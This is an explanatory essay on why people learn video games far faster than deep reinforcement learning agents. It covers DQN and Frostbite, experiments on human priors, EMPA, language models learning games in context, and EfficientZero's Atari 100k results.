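# What the gap in learning speed between humans and deep reinforcement learning implies about the brain

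## The Atari comparison and the argument built on it

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. The best-known comparison of people and computers on this measure uses video games. Someone who has never seen a simple arcade game can usually play it passably within minutes, while the artificial agents that first matched people across many such games, in 2015, had practised each one for hundreds of hours. Many researchers and people who forecast AI progress conclude that the brain must run a far more efficient learning algorithm, meaning the procedure that turns experience into knowledge or skill. Others attribute the difference to what people already know when they start playing, what evolution built into them, or how much computation a brain does on each moment of experience.

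The agents in this comparison come from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In a video game, the reward is usually a gain in score. Some of these agents are model-free, which means they learn directly which actions earn reward in which situations. Others are model-based and learn how the world responds to actions, then use that knowledge to plan. A commuter who turns left at the church out of habit behaves like a model-free agent, while one who uses a mental map behaves like a model-based agent and can more easily find another route when the road is closed.

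Most of the evidence comes from games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. Researchers compare results across games using the human-normalised score, which is (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score), so random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. To compare sample efficiency, they limit every agent to the same small amount of play and see which scores best. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) uses about two hours per game.

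### DQN and the professional tester

The original comparison used the Deep Q-Network, or DQN, which the AI company DeepMind published in 2015. DQN takes in recent frames of the screen and estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each available action. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward to expect from taking action *a* in situation *s* and playing as well as possible from then on. After a move, the training program forms a slightly better-informed estimate by adding the reward that actually arrived to the highest *Q* available in the next situation, which is discounted a little because it lies in the future. It then adjusts the network's connections to shrink the difference between the two estimates. DQN is model-free because it does not predict what the screen will show next. DeepMind built in very little beyond some general assumptions about images, and trained a new network for each of 49 games. DQN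 reached or passed human level on 29 of them.

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, worked out how much experience this took. DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game, which at 60 frames a second is about 924 hours, or 38 days of continuous play. The professional tester who supplied the human scores had about two hours of practice per game, so DQN had almost 500 times as much. The 924 hours don't include experience replay, in which DQN trained again on stored frames, on average about eight more times per frame.

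Their running example is Frostbite, a game from 1983. The player steers a small figure across rows of drifting ice floes. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to an igloo and turns the floe blue, and the figure has to enter the finished igloo before time runs out, without falling in the water or meeting a bird, crab or bear. DQN did badly at it. Later variants did much better, but slowly, as the figures that Lake and colleagues collected show:

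| Player | Experience of Frostbite | Share of the tester's score |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | none | about 1.5% |
| DQN (2015) | 924 hours | under 10% |
| Variant with smarter replay | 2 hours | under 3.5% |
| Same variant | 116 hours | 19% |
| Same variant | 231 hours | about 46% |
| Same variant | full training | 83% |
| Variant with smarter replay and more efficient parameter sharing | full training | 96% |

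(The percentages are raw shares of the tester's average of 4,335 points, not human-normalised scores, which is why random play comes out above zero.)

Lake and colleagues picked Frostbite, which is not a typical game, partly because DQN had particular trouble with games that need extended planning. DQN's low final score has held up less well than the early part of the learning curve, where an improved DQN was still barely above random after two hours of play. In tests from 2025, a DQN that had also trained on 200 million frames scored 5,431 points, above the tester's average, though under a different test procedure. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) argues more generally that standard DQN-like algorithms can be much more efficient than researchers tend to suggest.

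Two of the four authors then tried Frostbite themselves, each after watching about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Tomer Ullman scored 3,520 points after roughly five minutes of practice and 7,810 after fifteen. Joshua Tenenbaum scored 4,060 after five minutes and 6,710 after no more than twenty. So both passed the tester's average within about 20 minutes. The authors rightly call these experiments informal. There were only two players, both with a stake in the result, and their scores from single sessions are compared with an average over 30 sessions. They also had a video lesson, which was not part of DQN's training.

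### Learning curves for ordinary players

*Human Learning in Atari* provided better data in 2017. Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant played one unfamiliar game for at least 15 minutes, knowing only which keys to use. The researchers chose two games at which people beat the fully trained Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, and two at which the network beats people. The first two were Frostbite (71 players) and Venture (18), and the other two were Amidar and Stargunner (19 each).

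People scored above random play within the first minute. Within 15 minutes they reached the level of DeepMind's tester in three of the four games and had made good progress toward it in Amidar. In all four, they passed the network's 115-hour score within a few minutes. The comparison with the network is more reliable than the one with the tester. The curves plot each player's best score so far, which can only rise, against the tester's average, so they somewhat overstate how well the players did. That can hardly explain the difference between a few minutes and 115 hours.

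Tsividis and colleagues call the early comparison unfair for another reason: people start with a working visual system, while the network has to learn one from scratch. They therefore also compared rates of improvement at moments when the person and the network had equal scores, by which time the network had learned to process the game's images at least to some extent. On Venture they found no such moments, because people immediately scored higher than the network did at any point between 10 and 40 million frames.

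In a second experiment, Tsividis and colleagues varied how Frostbite players prepared. Players with no preparation averaged 356 points in their first episode. Those who had read the game's original manual averaged 1,848, and those who had watched 86 seconds of another person's competent play averaged 1,144. They equate a first-episode gain of this order with about five minutes of ordinary practice, so the YouTube videos were probably a real help to Ullman and Tenenbaum. The gain from the manual is what one would expect if people build a model of the game and plan with it. A manual mostly describes objects and their roles, so players have to turn that description into actions, whereas a video shows them moves to copy.

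The gap was still large for standard agents in 2026. In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model writes small browser games that both people and agents can play. They asked how much training an agent needs to match what a person scores in 100 seconds. Twenty people played eight games each, with instructions only about the controls, and the researchers trained two widely used algorithms, PPO and IMPALA, from scratch on the same games. At least one of the two algorithms reached the human average on six of the eight games. PPO needed 1 million steps to do so on a copy of Flappy Bird, and IMPALA needed 81 million on CoinRun, a platform game. Neither algorithm did so on the other two games, Caveflyer and VVVVVV.

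If the people's games ran at 60 steps a second, a common rate for browser games, 1 million steps is about 4.6 hours of play and 81 million is about 375 hours, compared with less than two minutes for the people. These figures are rough. The sample was only 20 people, many adults will have come across Flappy Bird or Breakout before, and Truong and colleagues offer the comparison to illustrate what their system can do. They also ran each algorithm in one configuration, without tuning it for particular games. PPO and IMPALA date from 2017 and 2018, and neither was designed to learn from scarce data. Agents designed for that do far better on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows about two hours of play per game.

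### From speed and flexibility to models of the world

Lake and colleagues began with the speed of human learning, added its flexibility, and then asked what sort of knowledge could produce both.

"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" speculates that new players learn fast because they quickly infer a general scheme of the game: its goal, the types of object in it, and how these interact. Learning Frostbite then becomes a series of small discoveries, such as that jumping on a floe changes its colour, that changing its colour adds to the igloo, and that fish are worth points. Players can make mistakes, for instance by taking the fish to be dangerous, and still do better than chance within minutes. DQN also relies on the points Frostbite awards for each active floe, which people can probably do without. These points lead the network towards the igloo step by step. Without them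 it would have to move at random until it happened to finish an igloo, whereas a person can work out that the igloo is the goal.

They support their claim about human flexibility by listing eleven alternative goals for Frostbite. A player might try to get the lowest possible score, come as close as possible to 300 points without going over, or beat a friend by only a little to avoid embarrassing them. Other goals are to die as quickly as possible, touch every floe exactly once, or finish each level at the last moment before freezing. They conjecture that a competent player could switch to any of these with little or no further learning. They did not test this on players, though few people who have played a game would doubt it.

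The step from flexibility to planning depends on how reinforcement learning separates a game's dynamics, the rule for what happens next when the player takes action *a* in situation *s*, from its reward. Most of the eleven goals change only Frostbite's reward, so a model-based agent that has learned the dynamics can put in the new reward and plan again at once. DQN has no separate record of the dynamics to reuse. It has only its *Q*-values, which already add up the old reward, so a new goal makes them wrong. Lake and colleagues find it hard to imagine how people could switch goals so easily without model-based planning.

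They propose that such a model is causal, meaning that it represents how things in the game bring about other things. They think people build it from intuitive physics and intuitive psychology, both of which appear very early in life. By two months or so, infants expect objects to persist, to move along continuous paths and not to pass through each other. Intuitive psychology is the understanding that agents have goals and act efficiently to reach them. It lets someone who watches an expert avoid the birds infer that birds are dangerous without ever being hit by one. Lake and colleagues accept that the brain also learns in a model-free way, but argue that it does not learn only in this way. They cite considerable evidence for model-free learning, including the firing of dopamine neurons, which closely resembles the error signal that model-free algorithms use.

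Of these claims, the one about flexibility has since had the most direct test. Lake and colleagues predicted that changing the colour or appearance of objects would be devastating for a trained DQN. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents trained on 200 million frames of a game and tested them, without further training, on modified versions, most of them easier. In one version of Frostbite, the ice floes stand still in neat lines, which removes the main difficulty. DQN's score fell from 5,431 to 198, and the best of the six algorithms fell from 8,349 to 28. When the researchers coloured the player's boxer red in Boxing, DQN went from 92 points to −2. In Pong, they made the opponent stand still whenever the ball was heading for the agent, and DQN went from winning by 19 points to losing by 15. Earlier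 work on Pong had found that this happens because agents learn to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which normally follows it.

Blüml and colleagues also had about 130 people play 15 of the games, with each person playing one. After 10 to 15 minutes of practice, participants played the original for 15 minutes and then a modified version for another 15. Their scores were higher on the modified version in 13 of the 15 games, slightly lower in one and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. The agents' scores fell further than the humans' on that game too. IMPALA held up best of the standard deep agents, but it still lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games.

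The contrast is somewhat less clear than it looks from these numbers. The people could learn during the test, for fifteen minutes, while the agents could not. The agents also did not always fail. DQN roughly quadrupled its score in a version of StarGunner where the flying enemies stay still. The tests also change the game but not its goal, so they bear more on what Lake and colleagues said about appearance than on the list of eleven goals. Still, an agent that understood Frostbite as a game about standing on floes should not collapse when the floes stop moving. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern for PPO on 15 games, including Frostbite, in *JAXtari*, a faster remake of the Atari games. Most modifications hurt the agents, and improvement was rare.

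Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive the game already divided into objects, with positions and sizes, instead of raw pixels. Changes of colour hardly affected these agents, as expected, but most changes to how a game plays still caused large drops in performance. This complicates the list of ingredients, because information about what the objects are does not by itself give an agent a usable model of what they do.

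### What Lake and colleagues concluded, and what it leaves open

Lake and colleagues' conclusion from the learning curves is more cautious than many later uses of it. They wrote that the curves suggest people and DQN may be learning "different kinds of knowledge, using different learning mechanisms, or both." They also declined to say where their ingredients come from. Intuitive physics, for example, might be innate, learned in childhood, or innate and then enriched by experience. They claimed that people already have such ingredients before they first play Frostbite, and that these explain much of how quickly people learn the game.

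A reviewer of an early draft objected that the comparison is unfair because people and DQN are solving different tasks. A person starts Frostbite after years of solving related problems, while DQN starts with no experience. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that this was another way of stating their point. They wrote that people never start from scratch, and "that is the secret to their success." The scientific problem is then to find out what form this earlier knowledge takes, how people acquire it, and how they use it so quickly.

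The reply does defend their thesis, which is about what human learning involves and not about which part of it makes it fast. They also give a reason to doubt that experience alone would close the gap. An algorithm called Actor-Mimic first learned 13 Atari games by imitating expert networks, with about 18 hours of each game. It could then reach scores on a new game in one or two million frames that might otherwise have taken four or five million. That is still hours of play, whereas they report anecdotally that a person needs a few minutes. Handwriting gives a more controlled comparison. After training on five alphabets, the best neural network classifiers made about five times as many errors as people in recognising a new character from a single example (23% against 4%). After training on 30 alphabets, they still made two to three times as many.

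The stronger claim, that the brain's learning algorithm is itself far more efficient, does not follow from this alone. How well someone plays after ten minutes depends on both their learning algorithm and their prior, which is whatever they bring to the task that makes some hypotheses likelier than others before any data. The Atari comparison changes both at once. Suppose two learners update their beliefs by Bayes's theorem, and every observation doubles the odds on the right hypothesis. One starts with even odds on it and the other with odds of one to a million. To reach odds of 99 to 1, the first needs 7 observations and the second needs 27, so the first looks almost four times as efficient even though their algorithms are identical. An observer therefore cannot identify the algorithm from learning speed alone, although this example does not show that priors can produce a factor of several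 hundred.

The argument is missing the premise that DQN would still need far more play than a person even if it had all the priors a person brings to Frostbite. Actor-Mimic and the handwriting results lend this some support, but 13 Atari games or 30 alphabets are a small part of an adult's experience. Tsividis and colleagues leaned towards general priors as the explanation. They thought specific knowledge about birds or ice plays a minimal role, and people who played a version with the animals blurred did no worse in their first episode than people who saw them clearly. They attributed people's fast learning mostly to the expectation that the world consists of lasting objects worth exploring, together with the ability to build models and plan. By the definitions used here, that expectation is a prior, while building models and planning are part of the algorithm.

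The most successful program to come out of this line of work is EMPA, described in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021). It builds a theory of each game, explores to improve it, and plans with the result. On 90 simple video games, EMPA learned about as efficiently as people, staying within a factor of ten of them on 79. The paper estimates that the gain over standard deep reinforcement learning could be a thousandfold for this limited class of games. But EMPA also combines built-in humanlike assumptions with a different way of learning, so its success does not show which matters more. Finding out would require removing the assumptions from EMPA, or adding them to DQN, and measuring how much play the modified program needs.

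## How much of the gap comes from prior knowledge

A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while companies train self-driving cars on billions of miles of data. People who credit prior knowledge for the difference point out that the teenager has already spent about seventeen years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. An essay on the forum LessWrong describes human drivers as "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run." Pretraining is the initial training on broad data, and fine-tuning is the shorter training that follows on the task itself. On this view, the agents in the Atari comparison look slow mainly because they start with almost no prior knowledge.

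### What a prior is worth in examples

Learning theory can put a number on this. Suppose a learner gives each hypothesis on a list a prior probability and then sees independent examples. It drops every hypothesis that an example contradicts, and picks the one with the highest prior among those that remain. Let *h* be the true hypothesis and *P*(*h*) its prior. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the learner's pick will be wrong on no more than a fraction *ε* of new cases once the number of examples *m* satisfies

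*m* ≥ (ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*

This is an Occam bound, named after Occam's razor because simpler hypotheses usually get higher priors. The proof starts with a bad hypothesis, meaning one that is wrong on more than a fraction *ε* of cases. It fits *m* examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than exp(−εm). The true hypothesis always fits the examples, so a bad one can be chosen over it only if its prior is at least *P*(*h*). There are at most 1/*P*(*h*) of those, because the priors add up to 1. The chance that any of them fits all *m* examples is therefore at most exp(−εm)/*P*(*h*), and requiring this to be no more than *δ* gives the formula.

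With *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, the bound gives about 6,960 examples if the true hypothesis has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and about 100 if the prior is 2⁻¹⁰. Both learners use the same procedure, but someone who only counted examples would think the second had an algorithm 70 times as good. For the gap to reach a factor of 500, roughly the ratio of DQN's practice time to the professional tester's, the first learner's prior would have to be about 2⁻⁷²⁰⁰, which is not absurd for a large neural network that starts from random connections.

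These numbers do not apply directly to Atari. The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, so a learner may need fewer. It also assumes independent examples, whereas players choose what to try next. But the bound does show that priors alone could in principle produce a gap of the observed size. To find out whether they do, researchers have to change what a learner knows and measure how its learning speed changes.

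### Taking knowledge away from people

For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, fetches a key and opens a door. They then made versions that hid what things were but kept the same layout and shortest route. Each version had 120 players, who knew that the arrow keys were the controls but didn't know the goal.

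| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures fill the empty space and hide where one can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading looks, such as spikes drawn as ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
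| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues masked together | 20 | 40 |

The most general expectations mattered most. Players lost more time when they could not tell where the objects were, or could not assume that similar-looking things behave alike, than when they could not recognise a key or a spike. This fits Tsividis and colleagues' finding that blurring the animals in Frostbite did not hurt players' performance.

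The 20 minutes can't be compared directly with the roughly 37 hours that MIT Technology Review reports for the best algorithm, because the two times come from different games. The game in the table was too hard for the agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested their agent on a much smaller game about a robot and a princess. Comparing the times anyway would make people about 1,200 times as fast as the machine with their visual cues and about 110 times as fast without them, which would suggest that masking removes one of three orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

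On that smaller game, 40 people finished in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key inputs. Another 40 played a version with uninformative textures and took two minutes and 6,500 inputs. The agent, which earned extra reward for curiosity, needed about 4 million inputs for either version. At the players' rate of about 50 inputs a second, that is 22 hours rather than 37. Masking therefore shrinks the gap from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold in the only like-for-like comparison. It slowed people elevenfold in the larger game, but we have no agent's time for that game.

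The elevenfold figure probably understates the value of priors in two respects. Even in the hardest version, players still knew that things fall down and that the left key moves them left. Turning the original game's picture on its side raised the time needed to finish it to about three minutes, as did reversing the keys. The researchers also made a version that combined the masking with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and they found it extremely hard even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times. The 20-minute average also probably leaves out the slowest players, because there was a 30-minute limit and so many people gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

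On the other hand, a screen full of decoys may mislead people as well as withhold information. In a follow-up, *Human-level but not human-like*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues found that people solved a game that showed only their own position much faster than one whose pictures defeated their visual priors. Misleading pictures therefore probably account for some of the 20 minutes. The experiments make a good case that people depend heavily on priors, but they don't show what explains most of the thousandfold gap. The masked players may have learned faster than deep reinforcement learning because of the priors they still had, a better learning algorithm, or both.

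### Building knowledge into a machine

EMPA, the program that learned simple video games about as fast as people, provides the opposite test, because its designers gave it much of the prior knowledge that Dubey and colleagues had tried to take away. According to *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, EMPA has a fixed vocabulary for describing games. An object may stay still, wander at random, fly like a missile, or chase or avoid something. Objects affect each other only when they touch, by a rule from a short list, such as pushing, destroying or picking up. The player wins or loses when the number of objects of some kind falls to zero. EMPA also receives the game as a list of objects and positions, so it does not have to learn to see.

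EMPA treats each complete set of rules as a hypothesis. It starts with all of them equally likely and uses Bayes's theorem to favour those that best predict what it observes. To learn more, it plans routes just to make two kinds of object touch for the first time. To win, it simulates the game forward under the most likely rules, with extra credit for reaching subgoals and getting closer to them.

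The vocabulary itself is a strong prior, even when all games are treated as equally likely. With ten kinds of object it can express more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games, which gives each a prior of about 2⁻¹²⁵. For the same *ε* and *δ* as before, about 900 examples are then enough under the Occam bound. The bound does not strictly apply to a player who chooses what to try, but people in the study generally finished a game within 1,000 actions, so the estimate is about the right size. The 90 test games also use the same description language as EMPA, so the games EMPA could consider practically always included the correct one or something close to it.

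The human players had no help from pictures either, as they saw only blocks of colour, which were shuffled from player to player. EMPA learned more efficiently than people did on about two-thirds of the games. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the 90 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps, as the median person did. Double DQN needed 250,000 steps to solve the first two levels and had not solved the rest after a million.

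Commenters on the LessWrong essay disagreed about how to interpret this result. One argued that if known methods match people once the methods have good priors, then much of human efficiency comes from priors. Another objected that EMPA is not a deep learning system and so provides no evidence about the gap between humans and deep learning.

Experiments that removed parts of EMPA one at a time support the view that the algorithm matters too. When its planned exploration was replaced with random exploration, or its aids to planning were removed, EMPA kept its whole vocabulary but failed at about as many games as Double DQN. So a learner with the right hypotheses also needs to be able to look for evidence and work out what to do with it. Prior knowledge and the algorithm are hard to separate completely, though, because EMPA's way of exploring makes sense only in a world where contact between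 objects is what matters. Nobody has shown that EMPA would do as well in a world that fits its vocabulary less closely.

### Pretraining the machine

Language models have prior knowledge that nobody wrote by hand. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested eight reasoning models, which are language models that write out a chain of reasoning before they act, on games from the same family as EMPA's. The human data came from 32 people who had each learned six games in a brain scanner, with nine levels per game and a minute per level. There were seven distinct games, not the twelve the paper reports, because its two sets of six have five in common.

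The models received each position as text giving the colour and location of every object. Their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed fixed. They learned in context, using only the record of play in their input to learn about each game. In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 first had to identify which object it controlled. It chose "up", the dark blue object moved up a square, and the model concluded that this object was the player.

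Botos and colleagues counted the steps each player took to win a level for the first time. They measured the distance between each agent's distribution of these counts and the human one, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means identical. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the closest at 0.28, and EMPA was at 0.49. Double DQN was at 3.07. EfficientZero V2, a model-based agent designed to learn from little play, was at 3.22, including the steps it spent on simplified practice levels. The paper's medians suggest that the logarithms are natural. If so, 0.28 means that an agent's step counts typically differ from human ones by about a third, and 3.07 means that they differ by a factor of about 20.

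The two reinforcement learning agents were not at a serious disadvantage. Botos and colleagues searched 256 configurations for each game and gave the agents the board with a separate layer for each type of object, so the agents did not have to work out which squares held the same thing. As with Blüml and colleagues' object-based agents, this information about the objects did not give them a model of how the objects behave.

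How often the models won is less clear. By the main count, people won 75% of levels, DeepSeek V3.2 65%, EMPA 64%, Double DQN 28%, and the weakest language model 11%. A supplementary table gives higher figures, with DeepSeek V3.2 at 87%, V4-Pro at 85% and people at 76%, probably because it leaves out levels that a model never reached. The discovery times include only levels that the player won. V4-Pro was not among the three best models in the main count, and the third won 55%, so V4-Pro's 0.28 describes its speed on roughly half of the levels at most.

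The researchers also used the models' internal activity to predict the brain signals of 21 of the players. That activity predicted the signals about ten times as well as the reinforcement learning agents' activity did, although the correlations were small, at most about 0.1. For this test, the models did not play the games but read each position afresh. Adding hints or cutting the history to a tenth made little difference to the predictions. The result therefore suggests that language models and people represent a game position in somewhat similar ways, which is relevant to their prior knowledge, but it does not show that they learn or plan alike.

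The study also favours the language models in other ways. The main prompt described grid games in general and gave hints on how to discover rules. The models may also have read about these games, some of which imitate well-known ones such as Zelda and Lemmings. Botos and colleagues could not control for that possibility.

Pretrained knowledge alone was also not enough. When the researchers turned off written reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2's share of levels won fell from 65% to 18%, and no model got above 31%. That may help explain why earlier attempts did worse. *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaMA-3.1-70B, an older model not trained to reason this way, as a baseline on ten similar games, with a scratch pad and prompts to reason step by step. Botos and colleagues describe its success as limited, and point to the older model and to prompts that treated each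 step separately.

### Getting better with practice

In "Reason to Play", people who had already won a level took a median of 32 steps to win it again, while the language models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some models repeated the exact route of their first win without improving on it, even when it had detours and their reasoning had included a shorter route. This happened mainly in the smaller models and rarely in the DeepSeek ones.

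Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, found a larger difference. They had 32 people play one of three strategy games at least 11 times, and ran four language agents that keep notes on past games for 128 games each. People gradually gave up short-sighted moves. In Four in a Row, for example, all 12 players' moves came to match a perfect solver's more often. The agents' improvements were inconsistent and often disappeared. In its fiftieth game, one agent misjudged the position and wrongly called a move winning, despite having a long strategy text. But people's moves improved much more than their results did. Their median win rate rose from 0 to 10% in Four in a Row and not at all in the other two games.

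*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points the other way, although its abstract emphasises that the best people beat the best agents. The researchers wrote 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Players had five or ten attempts at each game, and 100 points was a reference score at or near the best possible. The best person on each game scored 84.3 points on average, against 81.8 for the best agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code. But the best person was chosen separately for each game, from 21 to 30 people.

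The average participant peaked at 43.6 points and improved by 10.4 between the early and late attempts. Li and colleagues ran eleven models in a common setup, and ten beat both figures. The largest improvement was 25.2 points. The comparison is not perfectly even, because only the agents could write programs to analyse the games. People varied their approach more. After a drop in score, the top three players set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents using Claude Opus 5.

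The two studies used different games as well as different agents. Li and colleagues mostly tested whether a player could discover hidden rules, while Guo and colleagues explained the rules and tested whether practice improved judgement. Language agents may be good at discovering rules but unreliable at improving their judgement with practice, but confirming this would require testing the same agents on both kinds of game.

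### The data behind each further skill

Pretraining itself requires a lot of data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens, or pieces of words, by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. The LessWrong essay counters that a child hears words along with other sounds, sights and touch, which may amount to as much data as a model gets. Patel's reply to such arguments is that blind and deaf people miss much of this sensory data and are just as intelligent.

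Patel's main objection applies even if evolution or childhood can account for all of pretraining. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, but a pretrained model, by Patel's account, needs hundreds of experts to write worked examples and marking schemes for each skill. The model then attempts every task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. If prior knowledge were people's only advantage over machines, a model that already knows more than any person should learn a new skill with little instruction or practice.

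The LessWrong essay replies that models often do learn new things quickly. They can pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, or use a new programming interface after reading its documentation once. The game studies support this. V4-Pro's first wins took a median of about 65 steps, compared with 73 for people, and Li and colleagues' agents learned rules that contradict common sense within ten attempts.

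But this learning lasts only as long as the record of it stays in the model's input. When Li and colleagues withheld the record of earlier attempts from three of their models, the improvement disappeared. Patel is talking about lasting skills, which developers train into the weights, and the game studies don't show a model acquiring one of those from a few examples. Patel's own evidence is indirect, however. It comes from job advertisements and the revenue of companies that sell training data, so it reflects what developers find worth buying. As Patel points out, developers can spread the cost of a skill over billions of uses, so they have little reason to find out how few examples would be enough.

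Byrnes proposes holding experience fixed by giving a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then 30 hours of practice in a real car. Byrnes argues that no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person, because anyone who had one would have used it instead of the self-driving companies' approach. The essay agrees that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, but also attributes the gap to the size of the model that fits in a car's computer.

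## Known algorithms, brain size and evolution as explanations

In Atari games, some known algorithms learn nearly as much as a brain does from the same experience, whereas Byrnes assumes in the driving example that none learns as much. After the two hours of play per game that Atari 100k allows, the best agents now score higher across its 26 games than DQN did after 924 hours. The human tester also practised for about two hours per game, so the benchmark compares people and machines after about equal playing time.

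### How EfficientZero learns from little play

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to pass the human average on this benchmark. It is model-based and builds on MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari without being given the rules. One neural network compresses recent frames into a list of numbers, called a state. Another takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. A third proposes promising actions, and a fourth estimates a state's value, the total reward to expect from there on.

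EfficientZero chooses moves by searching. It picks a move that looks good or that it has rarely tried, predicts the resulting state, estimates that state's value, and uses the estimate to update the estimated values of the moves that led there. After 50 of these simulations, the moves it has visited most are usually better than the ones it would have proposed without searching. EfficientZero then trains its networks to propose such moves immediately, so the next search starts from better proposals.

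MuZero alone had a median human-normalised score of 0.23 on Atari 100k, and EfficientZero raised this to 1.09 with three changes. The most important change was to compare the state the model predicted for each real move with the state computed from the actual screen, and adjust the networks to bring the two closer. A reward is a single number and often zero, but a state contains hundreds of numbers, so the model can learn from every move. Without this change, the median score fell to 0.34.

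EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over the next few moves instead of exactly when each reward will arrive. In Pong, for example, predicting that a motionless paddle will miss the ball is easier than predicting the frame on which the point will be lost.

The remaining change deals with old experience. The rewards that followed an early position reflect how badly the agent played at the time, so they are a poor guide to what the position is worth now. EfficientZero re-analyses such positions with the formula

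*z* = *u*₁ + γ*u*₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹*u*ₙ + γⁿ*V*

Here *z* is the new estimate of the position's value, the *u*'s are the rewards that actually came next, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. *V* is the value that a fresh search gives to the position *n* moves later. EfficientZero uses a smaller *n* for older records, so that it relies less on outdated play.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cut the search from 50 simulations to 16 by sampling a few candidate moves and repeatedly dropping the worse half. Once its model is reasonably accurate, V2 also stops using the recorded rewards from old positions and instead averages the outcomes the model predicts from those positions.

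### Results on Atari 100k

The main rival to these agents is BBF, a large model-free agent from *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) that gets much of its efficiency from frequently replaying past experience and periodically resetting part of its network. TWISTER, from *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025), set a record for model-based agents that do not search ahead. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes a model-free agent that averages the estimates of several networks.

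| Agent | Play per game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 924 hours | 2.20 | 0.96 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 2 hours | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| BBF (2023) | 2 hours | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 2 hours | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| TWISTER (2025) | 2 hours | 1.62 | 0.77 |
| Averaged networks (2026) | 2 hours | 1.80 | 1.05 |

(Scores are human-normalised, over the 26 games of Atari 100k.)

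V2 still had the highest mean and median of these agents in 2026. A single agent can also learn all 26 games. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a score of 1.10 for one shared model, close to the 1.14 its researchers got from STORM, an earlier agent. Learning the games together saved memory but did not produce the large gain in score we would expect if each game made the next much easier.

V2's averages hide large differences between games. It beats the human score on only 15 of the 26, and two of those, Breakout and Demon Attack, account for about two-fifths of its mean. It scored 1,136 points on Frostbite against the tester's 4,335, 100 on Private Eye against nearly 70,000, and nothing on Freeway. V2 mostly wins at games with frequent points, where fast and precise reactions help, and mostly loses at games where rewards are rare or the player has to explore. The benchmark is already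 lenient in this respect, because, as Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) note in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, its games do not require advanced exploration or memory.

Scores at the two-hour limit also don't show how quickly people learn. The online players in Tsividis and colleagues' study reached the tester's level within 15 minutes in three of four games. In Botos and colleagues' games, where the main difficulty was discovering the rules, V2 was about as far from human learning speed as Double DQN was. But V2 starts each Atari game with random networks, while people start with everything they have learned in their lives. It still matches them on more than half of the games, which is good evidence that a large part of the original 500-fold gap came from DQN rather than from deep learning in general.

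### Whether imagined play counts as experience

Byrnes thinks two hours is the wrong figure to use when comparing V2 with a brain. Byrnes's example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing tens of millions of games against itself. If later work showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 games on a real board and could simulate the rest internally, the tens of millions would still be an important fact about how it learns.

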